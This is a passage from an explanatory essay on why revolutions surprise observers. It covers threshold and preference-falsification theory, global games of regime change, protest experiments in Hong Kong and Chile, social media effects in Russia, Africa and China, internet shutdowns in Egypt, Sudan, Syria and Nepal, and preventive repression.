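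Even a perfect list experiment would measure only private preferences, not how many others must act before each person will join them. In Kuran's model, a country where half the population is secretly hostile to the regime may be close to revolution or far from it, depending on these thresholds.

### Explaining surprises afterwards

This makes the theory hard to refute, because someone can explain any revolution by saying that the thresholds were close enough together, and the absence of one by saying that there was a gap somewhere.

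Kuran accepts that his theory cannot predict when revolutions will happen. He compares his work to research on why seemingly healthy people die suddenly of heart attacks. A doctor may understand such deaths quite well and still not know which patient will be next. *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995) argues that revolutions will keep surprising forecasters as long as people conceal their opinions. The sociologist François Chazel traces the underlying idea to Nikki Keddie, who argued in her work on Iran that events with drastic consequences need not have equally important causes.

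Kuran also explains why the same revolutions look inevitable in hindsight. Once people can speak freely, they voice many grievances, and a historian can use these to support almost any explanation.

The theory has some implications that evidence could contradict. Surprise uprisings should happen wherever repression keeps people from expressing their political preferences openly, as Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise* argued during the Arab Spring. They should also tend to follow a relaxation of repression, even if life is improving. Kuran cites Tocqueville's observation that the French Revolution drew much of its strength from districts near Paris where peasants had long been freer and richer than elsewhere. In Iran, the Shah gave the press more freedom and allowed civilians open trials before military tribunals, partly to forestall human rights pressure from President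 Carter.

A new regime should also distrust its own supporters, since some of them joined only when joining became safe. Kuran points to the French revolutionaries who guillotined Danton and Robespierre, and to the thousands of anti-Shah demonstrators whom the Islamic Republic later imprisoned or executed.

These cases fit Kuran's theory, but he chose them knowing how they ended, and a struggle for power among the victors would explain the purges just as well. A fair test would also include countries where repression eased and nothing happened. Computer simulations can't replace such a test. The critical essay *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) notes how easily threshold theories can be simulated, and *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) used simulations to look for the conditions that make political cascades more or less likely. But running Kuran's theory on a computer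 meant making it more precise and elaborate than the original, so the results depend partly on details he never specified.

### Whether public opposition is enough

Kuran's model has no separate army, so the opposition can win very easily. It dominates the government once its weighted share of public support passes one half.

Kuran gives a soldier much more weight than a civilian, so a ruler whose army is loyal may still have most of the weighted support even when crowds fill the streets. Revolutionaries have acted on the same assumption. Khomeini feared that the Shah would use his army of 700,000 to crush the movement, so he told his followers that the soldiers were their brothers and that they should appeal to the soldiers' hearts even if shot at. In Petrograd in 1917, the leaders of the factions focused on winning over the troops rather than arming the crowds.

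But when support is added up by weight, civilian opposition can make up for the loyalty of soldiers. Suppose the army carries 0.4 of the total weight and is entirely loyal, while every civilian has joined the opposition. The opposition's share is then 0.6 and the regime falls in the model, although a loyal army with enough ammunition might well clear the streets. If the army's weight were 0.6, the regime would survive. The result depends on the army's weight, which nobody knows how to measure in advance. In the invented country, by contrast, a crowd of any size loses to troops who are certain to obey.

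Kuran's account of Petrograd gives different causes for the crowd forming on 23 February and for its victory within four days. The crowd formed as rumours of a food shortage had people queuing, a large industrial complex had locked out 20,000 workers, hundreds of off-duty soldiers were looking for a distraction, and women left their factories early to march for Women's Day. Kuran explains the victory by the state of the garrison. The regiments that normally protected the Tsar were away at the front, and most of their replacements were new recruits, with less training and more sympathy for the mood of the city. They fell apart when they met the crowds, which nobody could have predicted from the thresholds of the people in the bread queues.

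## Protest as a game: free riding, coordination and common knowledge

In Kuran's model, people become more willing to join a protest as more others join. An older argument in economics implies that they become less willing. Suppose the government will withdraw a hated law if 1,000 people march against it, and each marcher loses a day's pay and risks arrest. Someone who expects 5,000 others to march can stay home, and the law will still be withdrawn. Economists call this free riding. The standard references are Mancur Olson's work of 1965 and Gordon Tullock's of 1971.

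Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Protests as Strategic Games* that most recent models of protest leave out free riding. They cite a review article that claims the opposite pattern, in which each person's turnout encourages others to turn out, "characterizes mass protests".

Free riding and coordination failure look the same from outside because both keep people at home. A person with a coordination problem would join the march if he were certain that others would too, while a free rider would stay home even if he were certain that it would succeed. Credible news that a huge crowd is coming therefore solves the coordination problem but makes free riding worse. Overcoming free riding requires a reward that only participants get, such as pay, company or the respect of friends.

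One person almost never decides the outcome of a revolt, so people who cared only about the outcome would hardly ever march, whatever they expected others to do. To explain why people do march, economists usually assume that taking part also brings a personal benefit. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, whom Cantoni and colleagues quote, assumes that some of the benefits of a change of regime go only to those who took part, perhaps because they gain status afterwards or value having been part of a victory.

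### Knowing what others know

Suppose two neighbours, Anna and Boris, both hate the ruler, and each would march if and only if the other did. A friend tells each of them privately that the other hates the ruler. Each now knows the other's opinion, but neither knows that the other has been told. As far as Anna can tell, Boris still thinks she is loyal and will stay home, so she stays home too. Boris reasons the same way and also stays home.

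If the friend had told them both at one table, each would have seen the other hear it. The fact would then be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies and widely watched broadcasts matter because they let each member of the audience see or infer that the rest have received the same information.

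East German television did something similar in October 1989 when the main evening news covered the Leipzig march. Anyone who knew how many households watched the programme could infer that the whole country had heard about the crowd. A rumour about the march, passed from person to person, could have been just as accurate without allowing people to infer this.

### A game of attack

Economists have put these ideas into a model called a global game of regime change. Let θ be the regime's strength. The regime falls if the share of citizens who attack it exceeds θ. Each attacker loses c, a number between 0 and 1, whatever happens, and gains 1 if the regime falls. So an attacker gets 1 − c if the regime falls and −c if it survives, while anyone who stays home gets 0.

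Suppose first that θ is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1. If everyone expects everyone else to attack, they all attack and win, but if everyone expects the others to stay home, they all stay home. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, so the model does not predict which outcome will occur.

A little private uncertainty removes this ambiguity. Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, credits Carlsson and van Damme with introducing the method in 1993 and Morris and Shin with applying it to currency attacks in 1998. Each citizen now sees only an estimate of θ, with a small random error. Apart from this estimate, citizens have no information about the regime's strength, an assumption economists call a diffuse prior.

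A citizen attacks if he estimates the regime's strength to be below zero, because he thinks it will probably fall whatever anyone does. Someone with a slightly higher estimate knows that others may have seen such low numbers and will attack, so he attacks too. Similarly, people who think the regime is unbeatable stay home, and someone with a slightly lower estimate stays home because he knows that others may have done so. Reasoning from both ends leads to a single estimate, x\*, below which everyone attacks and above which everyone stays home. The regime falls if its actual strength is below a critical level, θ\*.

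Two conditions determine θ\*. A citizen whose estimate is exactly x\* must be indifferent between attacking and staying home, so he must think that the regime will fall with probability c. For him, the regime falls if its true strength is below θ\*, which means that his error (his estimate minus the truth) is larger than x\* − θ\*. So

P(error > x\* − θ\*) = c

The second condition is that a regime of strength θ\* must be on the edge of falling, with a share of exactly θ\* attacking it. Citizens facing that regime attack if their estimates are below x\*, which means that their errors are smaller than x\* − θ\*. So

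P(error < x\* − θ\*) = θ\*

The two probabilities add up to 1, which gives θ\* = 1 − c. If the cost of attacking, c, is 0.7, regimes with strength θ below 0.3 fall. If the ruler raises c to 0.8, only regimes with θ below 0.2 fall.

| Regime's strength | Could fall if everyone attacked? | Outcome when c = 0.7 | Outcome when c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | Yes | Falls | Falls |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | Yes | Falls | Survives |
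| 0.3 to 1 | Yes | Survives | Survives |
| 1 or more | No | Survives | Survives |

A small rise in the cost can sharply reduce turnout. Suppose the errors are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 and the regime's strength is 0.25. At a cost of 0.7, x\* is 0.26, so 55 per cent of citizens attack and the regime falls easily. At a cost of 0.8, x\* is 0.14, which is below the lowest possible estimate of 0.15, so nobody attacks.

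Each explanation of why revolts fail fits some of the regimes in the table. When attacking costs 0.7, regimes with strengths between 0.3 and 1 survive only because citizens fail to coordinate. Regimes with a strength of 1 or more survive any turnout, so better coordination would only add people to a failed revolt.

Soldiers and police don't make decisions in this game, but their loyalty affects both θ and c. A garrison that is sure to obey raises θ, because a larger crowd is needed to beat it, and raises c, because marching becomes more dangerous. If the troops became less loyal, both numbers would fall and turnout might surge. An observer who saw only the surge could easily attribute it to better coordination. Some later models treat soldiers as players who make their own decisions.

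The game also has no free riding, because victory is worth 1 only to those who attacked. If it were worth 1 to everybody, staying home would always be better by c, since one person's absence doesn't change the outcome in a large country. Nobody would attack, even if the regime's strength were only 0.01. Whether the game describes real revolts therefore depends on how much of the benefit people can get only by taking part.

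The single answer also depends on citizens' shared beliefs about the regime's strength being vague enough compared with their private estimates, as shown in earlier work cited by Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025) in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*. A precise public announcement of θ would restore the two self-fulfilling outcomes. In this game, common knowledge of the regime's strength therefore makes a revolt possible where private doubts had ruled it out, but doesn't guarantee one.

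### Propaganda and shows of force

A ruler who can't make himself stronger can try to look stronger. In Chris Edmond's 2013 analysis of this, citizens are rational and know that the regime has a motive to exaggerate. According to Lukyanov and Makhmudova's summary of his result, propaganda can still deter them, especially if they can't fully separate it from honest information.

Lukyanov and Makhmudova add an opposition leader who tries to lower citizens' estimates of the regime's strength, θ. Each citizen's estimate is θ + y − z plus an error, where y is the regime's propaganda and z is the opposition's. Unlike Edmond's citizens, theirs take what they see at face value, which probably makes propaganda look more effective than it is. Neither side sends messages if θ is below 0 or above 1, because citizens' beliefs can't change the outcome in those cases.

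The model also includes partisans, who attack whatever they hear. If there is no propaganda and the other citizens know that a share α of the population are partisans, the critical strength rises from 1 − c to α + (1 − α)(1 − c). When the cost of attacking, c, is 0.7 and a tenth of the population are partisans, it rises from 0.3 to 0.37. The partisans add to the number of attackers, and other citizens become more willing to attack because they know the partisans will.

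The paper's best-known claim may not hold. According to the abstract, a regime on the brink of collapse refrains from propaganda while the opposition continues. But in the one case the paper solves fully, with a cost of 0.5, both sides send the same positive amount of propaganda at the tipping point, and their messages cancel out.

Lukyanov considers a ruler who openly makes it more dangerous to attack him, for instance by strengthening his security forces. This would always help him if citizens considered only the danger, but they may also ask why he did it. Lukyanov argues that a heavy police presence can suggest that the ruler fears collapse, and so encourage an attack. In his formal solution, however, only rulers of middling strength act, since very weak ones can't afford to and very strong ones don't need to. Citizens who see the measure therefore infer that the ruler isn't among the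 weakest, and nobody attacks. Harsher measures can still leave the ruler worse off, because he has to pay for them.

Once citizens draw conclusions from the ruler's policy, the cut-off at 1 − c no longer applies. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan showed in 2006 that such signals can bring back several possible outcomes, and Lukyanov finds a range of them in his version.

### What Hong Kong students did when they learned the numbers

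All these models assume that people are more willing to protest when they expect more people to join them. Cantoni and colleagues tested this around Hong Kong's annual democracy march of 1 July 2016. A week before the march, they asked students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology whether they planned to go, and paid them for correctly guessing what percentage of the others in the study planned to. The day before the march, they told a random two-thirds of the students the true figure, 17 per cent. Two weeks after the march, they asked all 1,234 students whether they had gone.

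Students who had guessed too low learned that more of their peers planned to march than they had thought. Compared with similar students who weren't told, they raised their forecasts of actual turnout by about 4.5 percentage points, and their own turnout was 2.1 points lower. Students who had guessed too high cut their forecasts by about 9.5 points, and their own turnout was 6.4 points higher. As free riders would, students turned out less when they expected a bigger crowd and more when they expected a smaller one.

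This effect rests on small numbers, since only 37 students (3 per cent) marched. Among those who had guessed too high, 18 of the 248 who heard the true figure went, compared with one of the 113 who didn't. Among those who had guessed too low, it was 8 of 585 compared with 10 of 288, a difference significant only at the 10 per cent level. Still, the effect appeared in both groups, even though the true figure was lower than one group expected and higher than the other did. Students who wanted to please the researchers would probably have produced the opposite pattern, by saying they had joined a march they had just heard was popular.

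The researchers relied on what the students told them. They had checked the students' honesty with list experiments, which found no sign that students were hiding their views on independence for Hong Kong. But some students did conceal their support for violence in pursuit of political rights. When asked directly, 22 per cent supported it, while the list experiment put the figure at about 39 per cent. Attending a legal and peaceful march was presumably easier to admit to than supporting violence.

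Free riding is only one possible reason for the result. Students who scored as more generous were more likely to march, even after accounting for their politics, which fits the idea that marchers were making a personal sacrifice for something everyone would enjoy. Marching in a small crowd may also be a better way to show commitment, and marchers who had learned that turnout would be lower than they expected had more radical friends than other marchers did. Students also believed that a bigger march was more likely to succeed but more likely to provoke a violent crackdown.

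### Classmates and friends

A year later, some of the same researchers studied what keeps people marching. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) offered randomly chosen students HK$350 to help estimate the size of the 2017 march, which required attending it. Some of the other students got a similar offer to count metro passengers the following weekend. The researchers also varied how many students in the same subject and year got the march offer. In some of these groups nobody or only one person got it, and in others half or three-quarters did.

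Among 849 students, the offer raised turnout in 2017 by about 10 percentage points. In 2018, when nobody was paid, students who had received the offer were about 5 points more likely to march. Almost all of the 2018 effect came from groups in which many classmates had also received the offer. The estimated effect was about 8 points in groups where three-quarters of students had received it, about 3 points where half had, and slightly negative where at most one had. Students in the heavily treated groups also reported more new or closer friendships with politically active people, so the researchers think that marching together created ties that brought people back.

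Bursztyn and colleagues reconcile this with the 2016 result by distinguishing friends from strangers. News about the student body as a whole changes a person's view of whether he is needed at the march and whether it might provoke the police, while a friend's attendance makes the day more enjoyable and easier to arrange.

This is plausible, but the 2017 march gives it little support. The offer had the same effect that year regardless of how many classmates had received it. Students without the offer were not noticeably more likely to march when many of their classmates were being paid to, perhaps because they didn't know about the payments. The benefit of having classmates along appeared only a year later, and only among students who had received the offer themselves.

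Evidence from Chile points more clearly towards coordination. In *Collective action in networks*, González (2020) used daily attendance records for more than 500,000 secondary-school pupils during the 2011 mass protests over the education system. On 16 June, a national day of protest, 21 per cent of pupils at schools that stayed open were absent, compared with an average of 7 per cent the year before.

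Classmates tend to resemble each other, so they may skip school together only because they share the same views. To get around this, González used pupils' past classmates as their networks. Two similar pupils at one school could then have different networks, and so different exposure to an early university protest. He found that pupils were more likely to skip school when more of their network did, and that the effect grew markedly once a majority was absent. His working paper *Collective Action in Networks* (2018) had put the turning point lower, reporting that pupils joined only when more than 40 per cent of their network did. Both findings look much like the thresholds that Granovetter and Kuran described.

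On average, though, the response was less than one for one. Suppose each extra percentage point of absence in a network adds another half a point. An initial rise of 10 points then leads to another 5, then 2.5 and so on, until the total levels off at 20 without spreading to everyone. A runaway cascade needs a stronger response than this over at least part of its course, most likely at the point where a majority has joined.

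Skipping school had consequences, since pupils who did it on the protest day got lower marks and were a third more likely to have to repeat the year. But Chile was a democracy, and a pupil who stayed away from school may not have joined the march.

### Whether numbers bring safety

None of these students was trying to overthrow a government. Cantoni and colleagues think free riding is most likely in long-running movements under partly free governments, and that coordination may matter more in a single confrontation that crushes either the dictator or the movement. This is reasonable, because students in 2016 could expect another march the following year, while people who miss a revolution can't join it later. But the researchers didn't test this, so no experiment has yet tested the coordination view on an actual revolt.

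Their result does show that thresholds are not a general fact about protest. A few people who become less willing to protest as others join can stop a cascade. In Kuran's society of ten, after the second person's bad encounter with an official, the fourth joins when opposition reaches 30 per cent. If he decides instead that three protesters can manage without him, opposition never reaches the 40 per cent at which the fifth would join, and the revolution ends with three people.

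The students' fear of a crackdown also makes it harder to separate the role of coordination from that of the enforcers. If the police can make only 100 arrests, a marcher's risk of arrest is one in ten in a crowd of 1,000 and one in a thousand in a crowd of 100,000, so each new arrival makes the others safer. But if the police ignore small marches and shoot at large ones, news of a growing crowd is a reason to stay home. The same forecast of turnout can therefore lead people to join or stay away, depending on what they expect the police to do.

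## Social media and internet shutdowns

If revolts fail mainly because citizens cannot coordinate, easier communication should increase protest turnout, and cutting communication should reduce it. There is evidence on both predictions because mobile phones and social media have spread across most of the world since the late 1990s, and governments have often shut them off.

Students and city dwellers spend more time online and also protest more, and this might be true even if neither habit affected the other. Comparing places with many social media users to places with few is therefore not enough to show that social media causes protests. Three teams of economists looked for ways to separate the technology's effect from other differences between places.

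### A student network in Russia

In December 2011, Russians protested against fraud in a parliamentary election. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, studied whether VK, the country's most popular social network, had increased participation. On the first weekend, people protested in about 13 per cent of the 625 cities in their data.

Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. He invited fellow students through a university forum and approved each account himself. These students attracted friends and relatives back home, so VK spread earlier in cities that happened to have sent many students to the university in Durov's years. The economists predicted each city's VK use in 2011 from the number of its students at the university who were in Durov's five-year age group, holding constant the numbers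 in the age groups just above and below. They estimated that 10 per cent more VK users raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 per cent.

Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova later found that they had used the wrong coordinates for 58 cities, which distorted those cities' distances from Moscow and Saint Petersburg. With the right coordinates, the two distances were almost perfectly correlated, and the number of Durov's contemporaries no longer reliably predicted VK use. In *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”* (2023), they argue that this is a technical problem and solve it by using driving distances instead of straight-line distances. The estimates then become about 4.3 percentage points and 18 per cent.

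They chose this solution after the obvious correction had failed, so the results call for some caution. The estimates are also imprecise, and the effect on the chance of a protest could be anywhere from about 2 to 12 percentage points. But other simple solutions, such as using only the distance to Saint Petersburg, gave similar results. Even in the version that failed, cities that had sent more students in Durov's years were more likely to have a protest.

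A social network can raise protest turnout by giving people new reasons to be angry, or by helping people who are already angry to act together. VK seems to have done the latter. In cities with more VK users, the government did better in elections and opinion polls, and a few weeks before the protests fewer people said they might join one. VK's effect on protest was greater in larger cities, and among those cities there was less protest where users were split between VK and Facebook. News of the fraud circulated on both networks, but people on different networks would have found it harder to make plans together.

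Enikolopov and colleagues acknowledge that the polls were taken before the election and so can't show any later change in opinion. VK may have helped the government until then and hurt it once users began sharing evidence of fraud.

The Russian result is consistent with the free riding that Cantoni and colleagues found in Hong Kong. Their experiment changed only students' beliefs about turnout. People could also use VK to find out where and when to meet, which made it easier to join a protest whatever they believed about turnout.

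### Phones in Africa and microblogs in China

In *Liberation Technology* (2020), Manacorda and Tesei studied the spread of basic mobile coverage across Africa between 1998 and 2012. They relied on coverage spreading more slowly in places with more lightning, which damages phone equipment.

In good economic times, mobile phone coverage had no effect on protest. But according to *Liberation Technology*, the economists' own summary in Microeconomic Insights, when economic growth fell by about 4 percentage points, protests per head rose by 8 to 23 per cent more in an area with full coverage than in one with none, depending on which count of protests they used. These counts rely on news reports, and phones may help reporters hear about protests, but surveys of whether people had protested gave similar results.

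The economists also used the survey to divide the effect into two roughly equal parts. People with coverage responded more strongly to a bad economy, which the economists attribute to better information, and more strongly to their neighbours' protests, which they attribute to better coordination. The coordination explanation predicts only the second part.

China is a harder test because its government censors so much. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024), in *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, used 13.2 billion posts from Weibo, a microblogging service launched in August 2009. To measure how closely two cities were connected, they counted how often users in one reposted messages from the other, leaving out posts about protests and strikes. They then checked whether a protest in one city was followed within two days by protests in the cities connected to it. They found little sign of this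 before Weibo, even between cities that Weibo would later connect closely.

On any given day, an average of about 0.5 cities among the other 247 in the data had a protest. Because of Weibo, a protest in one city raised that average by 0.17, or 34 per cent. For strikes, the increase was 21 per cent. Protests also spread from one cause to another, for example from corruption to the environment. This spread matters because the Chinese government tolerates many small local protests but is wary of any that might grow into a national movement.

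Small increases like this can build on each other. Just before Weibo, the largest wave of protests in a single week reached cities with about 4 per cent of China's population. The economists estimate that by 2013 this share would have been 6 per cent without Weibo and nearly 15 per cent with it. But only a small fraction of the people in those cities would have been protesting.

Weibo helped protests spread although it carried hardly any posts that helped people organise. Most posts about protests described their causes and expressed anger or sympathy. Qin and colleagues suggest several reasons why such posts might spread protest. One is that people may take news of a protest elsewhere as a sign that the authorities are currently allowing protests. If so, Weibo users were learning about the police as well as about each other, and the result supports the enforcer explanation as much as the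 coordination one.

### What Chinese censors delete

For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before the censors could remove them, then saw which ones the censors removed.

They concentrated on sudden bursts of posts about one subject. According to a summary by Lantern, the censors' deletion rate rose by an average of 27 percentage points during bursts about events that might lead to collective action, but fell by 1 point during bursts about government policy and by 4 points during bursts about other news. When an event might lead people to act together, the censors deleted posts supporting the government about as often as posts attacking it. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* gives the example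 of the artist Ai Weiwei, whose arrest in April 2011 led to a burst of posts and a sharp increase in censorship.

*Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts King and colleagues' view with another, that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Cases like Ai Weiwei's fit both views, since his arrest could have embarrassed the party as well as drawn a crowd. Even if King and colleagues are right, their evidence mainly shows where the government thinks the danger lies, as a ruler's spending on his guards does.

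The censors didn't delete every post about protests. Qin and colleagues found about 4 million posts that mentioned protests or strikes between 2009 and 2013. They think the government leaves some of them up to learn about local problems and the public mood, but these posts still spread protest.

Between 2014 and 2017, when the Chinese government controlled the media more tightly, the spread of protests through Weibo fell by about half, while the spread of strikes, which the government considers less threatening, hardly changed. This is consistent with the idea that restricting communication reduces protest. But the government had also become more sensitive about protests, so people may have protested less because they were more afraid of the police.

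### What a shutdown blocks

Besides deleting posts, a government can tell internet providers to slow connections until people can no longer send photos or videos. It can also block a platform by telling providers to stop looking up its address or to discard traffic going to it. Users can often get around such a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts their traffic and sends it through a server abroad, so the provider cannot see which sites they visit.

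A government can go further and have phone companies switch off mobile data, and sometimes calls and text messages too. In a full shutdown, internet providers withdraw the routing information that foreign networks need to send traffic into the country. VPNs don't help because they need an internet connection. Satellite links may still work for the few people who have them.

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, up from 283 in 39 countries the year before. The count includes blocks on single platforms. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, so the total is a poor measure of how often governments were trying to stop a revolt.

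During a revolt, a shutdown makes it harder for organisers to reach people. It may also anger people who had no interest in the protest until they lost touch with their families or couldn't do their jobs. And it keeps soldiers and police from finding out whether their colleagues elsewhere are killing protesters or refusing to.

### Egypt, Sudan and Syria

Shortly after midnight on 28 January 2011, three days into the protests against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's main internet providers cut almost all their connections to the outside world. Mobile phone networks also went down. Phone calls resumed the next day, but the internet did not return until 2 February.

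In *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (2014), Navid Hassanpour found that protests in Cairo spread to many more places on 28 January 2011, the day the Egyptian government shut down the internet and mobile phone service. He argues that the shutdown made the unrest impossible to ignore, forced people to go out and talk face to face, and produced many scattered protests that were harder to control than one big gathering.

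However, activists had already called for mass protests after midday prayers that Friday. As with Leipzig's Mondays, people knew when to come, and they could gather at the mosques without needing phones to coordinate. The crowds would probably have grown even without the shutdown. The shutdown clearly failed to keep people at home, but the case is weaker evidence that it brought them out.

Governments cut communications when they expect trouble, so shutdowns would coincide with large protests even if they reduced turnout. This problem affects almost every study of shutdowns. Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo (2020), in *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness*, found that protests in African countries often continued through shutdowns and sometimes escalated. This makes it hard to believe that shutdowns reliably stop protests, but it doesn't show how large the protests would have been with the network on.

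In Sudan, security forces killed more than a hundred people while breaking up a sit-in in Khartoum on 3 June 2019, and the ruling generals cut off most internet access. On 30 June, huge crowds marched against the generals. Local committees had spread the word through leaflets, text messages and door-to-door visits. This took them almost four weeks, so a shutdown may delay a mass protest even when it doesn't prevent one.

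Shutdowns can also accompany killing. Anita Gohdes (2015), in *Pulling the Plug*, compared records of killings in Syria's civil war with the dates of network outages. Government forces killed significantly more people during outages, especially in areas where they were fighting armed rebels. She also estimated how many deaths had gone unrecorded before and during the outages, and found no sign that the government was using the shutdowns to hide atrocities from outsiders. She thinks it was more likely trying to make it harder for its opponents to organise during an offensive. A government facing unarmed crowds, however, may have other reasons for a shutdown.

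Soldiers may not learn of the killings in time, even if outside observers eventually do. Suppose a conscript in a provincial town is ordered to shoot. If he has seen a video of a unit in the capital joining the protesters, he may expect the ruler to fall and be reluctant to obey. A video of troops shooting unarmed students might turn him against the ruler, or it might persuade him that other soldiers are still obeying. During a shutdown, he knows little beyond what his officers tell him.

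A shutdown's effect on soldiers is very difficult to measure, because researchers seldom know what soldiers had heard before they decided whether to obey. But because a shutdown may also influence soldiers, it cannot cleanly test the coordination explanation. If a revolt failed during a shutdown, as in Iran in January 2026, the shutdown could have kept citizens from gathering, soldiers from refusing orders, or both.

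Shutdowns also hurt the ruler, because his police can no longer follow what people are doing online. In a later study of Syria, *Repression Technology* (2020), Gohdes found that government killings were more targeted where people had internet access than where they didn't.

### Nepal, September 2025

On 4 September 2025, Nepal's government ordered a block on 26 social media platforms, including Facebook, YouTube, WhatsApp and Discord, because the companies had not registered with the authorities. The rest of the internet still worked, and so did TikTok, which had registered. In the weeks before, young Nepalis had been sharing posts about the luxurious lives of politicians' children, in a country where many people have to go abroad for work. Many of them saw the ban as an attempt to silence them.

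On 8 September, thousands of mostly young people marched in Kathmandu against corruption and the ban. Some broke through the barriers near parliament, and police fired live ammunition. Nineteen people died that day. The home minister resigned, and the government lifted the ban that night.

This didn't end the protests. The next day, crowds defied a curfew and set fire to parliament, the Supreme Court, the main government complex and the homes of leading politicians. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned that afternoon. Army helicopters took ministers to safety, and soldiers took control of the streets in the evening. The death toll eventually passed seventy.

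The protesters had no agreed leader to put in Oli's place. Many of them met on a Discord server with more than 100,000 members, run by the youth organisation Hami Nepal. After long debates, they held an online poll, and Sushila Karki, a former chief justice known for fighting corruption, came first. The poll had no legal force, and people living abroad could take part. But the protesters' representatives put her name forward in negotiations with the army chief. On 12 September the president appointed Karki interim prime minister, and parliament was dissolved ahead of an election in March 2026.

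The ban probably did little to hinder the organisers, since they still had TikTok and VPNs. But it gave people already angry about corruption a new grievance and an immediate reason to march. The killings seem to have brought out more people than they frightened away. Because the ban had been lifted and the internet was working, people could quickly learn what the police had done.

The police and army also affected the outcome. The police obeyed orders on 8 September, and the revolt grew. On 9 September, the army protected ministers but did not clear the streets in time to save the government. Nepali media reported that the army chief had advised Oli to resign. If that is true, the army had at least declined to keep him in power by force. It is less clear whether it refused an order or never received one. As the elected head of a coalition government, Oli perhaps also had less to fear from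 giving up office than a dictator would.

### More protesters and more victories

Phones and social media make organising easier without directly changing whom soldiers obey. If revolts fail mainly because citizens cannot coordinate, the spread of these technologies should make more revolts succeed. The studies of Russia, Africa and China cannot show whether this happened, because they measured only protests.

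In the Russian cities that had protests in December 2011, only about 0.4 per cent of residents took part. Enikolopov and colleagues estimated that 1,000 more VK users in an average city meant about 50 more protesters. The government survived, and Vladimir Putin won the presidency again in March 2012.

Even in the first version of the invented country, where turnout is the main obstacle, making turnout a third more likely would raise the chance of success only from 2 per cent to about 2.7 per cent.

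Qin and colleagues mention two protests in 2013 that grew rapidly with the help of social media. In Turkey, a small group tried to save Istanbul's Gezi Park from developers, and hundreds of thousands of people eventually joined them. Police cleared the park and the government stayed in power. In Ukraine, opposition leaders used Facebook and Twitter to call people to protest after President Viktor Yanukovych failed to sign an agreement with the European Union. He fled Kyiv the following February, as the police guarding the government district withdrew.

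## Arresting organisers before a protest can form

In both Istanbul and Kyiv, police faced crowds that had already gathered. A ruler has less to fear if the crowd never forms. In February 2011, although nobody had marched, police in Zimbabwe arrested about 45 people who had met in Harare to watch news footage of the uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt. Arrests like these are preventive repression, the use of surveillance, arrest or restriction to stop a protest before it forms. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from suppressing dissent after it appears. Zimbabwean soldiers did the latter in August 2018, when they fired on a crowd in Harare and killed six people.

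Preventing a protest also tends to cause a ruler less trouble abroad than violently suppressing one. The United States expressed concern about the 2011 arrests, but it imposed sanctions on an army commander over the 2018 shootings.

### Taking one person out of the sequence

Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90 per cent. If the police do nothing, all ten join the opposition one after another. If the police jail the person with the threshold of 10 beforehand, opposition stops at 10 per cent, because the next person will not join until it reaches 20. Jailing the person with the threshold of 50 would stop it only at 50 per cent, and jailing the last person would hardly reduce it.

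The police can't see anyone's threshold, but people with low thresholds tend to reveal theirs by holding meetings and printing leaflets while everyone else is still pretending to support the government. Preference falsification therefore hides followers from the police much better than it hides organisers.

An arrest achieves little if someone else can take the jailed person's place. Suppose a protest needs all five of its organisers, and the police have a one in five chance of catching each of them. The protest goes ahead only if all five escape, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about a third. If any one of the five could run it alone, the police would have to catch them all, which has a probability of about one in 3,000.

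Arrests also change the thresholds of the people still free, since fear raises thresholds and anger lowers them. If jailing the second person in the sequence made the others so angry that every threshold above zero fell by 10 points, all nine would end up openly opposing the regime.

### Sensitive dates in China

Organisers don't need to announce a date for a protest if everyone already remembers one, such as 4 June, the anniversary of the Tiananmen killings. However, the police know the date too. In *Focal Points, Dissident Calendars, and Preemptive Repression*, Truex (2019) studied when the Chinese authorities detained dissidents between 1998 and 2014, and he estimates that such dates alone account for more than 20 per cent of the detentions.

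Detentions around these dates tended to be shorter and to involve less formal criminal procedure, a pattern he calls "catch-and-release". Short detentions make sense if the aim is to break a threshold sequence, since an organiser only has to be absent until the date has passed. Detentions in Tibet suggest that the dates differ between groups. For Tibetans, an obvious one is 10 March, the anniversary of the 1959 uprising.

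Truex used a database of political prisoners kept by a commission of the US Congress. The McConnell Center's *Dr Who China and Unknown Soldiers* (2016), an account of a talk by Truex, notes that Chinese secrecy limited what he could find. Short and informal detentions are presumably the easiest to miss, so the true share could well be higher.

Carter and Carter (2020), in *Focal Moments and Protests in Autocracies*, argue that pro-democracy anniversaries in China help protesters coordinate, and that this benefit outweighs the repression the anniversaries attract. People already know the date, so nobody has to announce it, which helps most where making an announcement is dangerous. Truex could also be right, because the police may detain more people around an anniversary and still face more protests than on an ordinary day. Measuring the effect of the detentions would require knowing how many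 people would have protested without them.

### Police files from Guatemala

Guatemala's National Police left an archive of some 10 million documents that they never expected outsiders to read. In *Political Repression and the Destruction of Dissident Organizations*, Sullivan (2016) used it to compare the effects of prevention and suppression between 1975 and 1985. After a pilot study showed that two offices held over 95 per cent of the politically relevant papers, he and his team went through more than 300,000 documents from those offices and recorded what dissidents and the authorities did in each municipality each month.

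Open challenges to the government became less common when the authorities targeted hidden organising, such as meetings, training and fundraising, but more common when they attacked the open challenges themselves.

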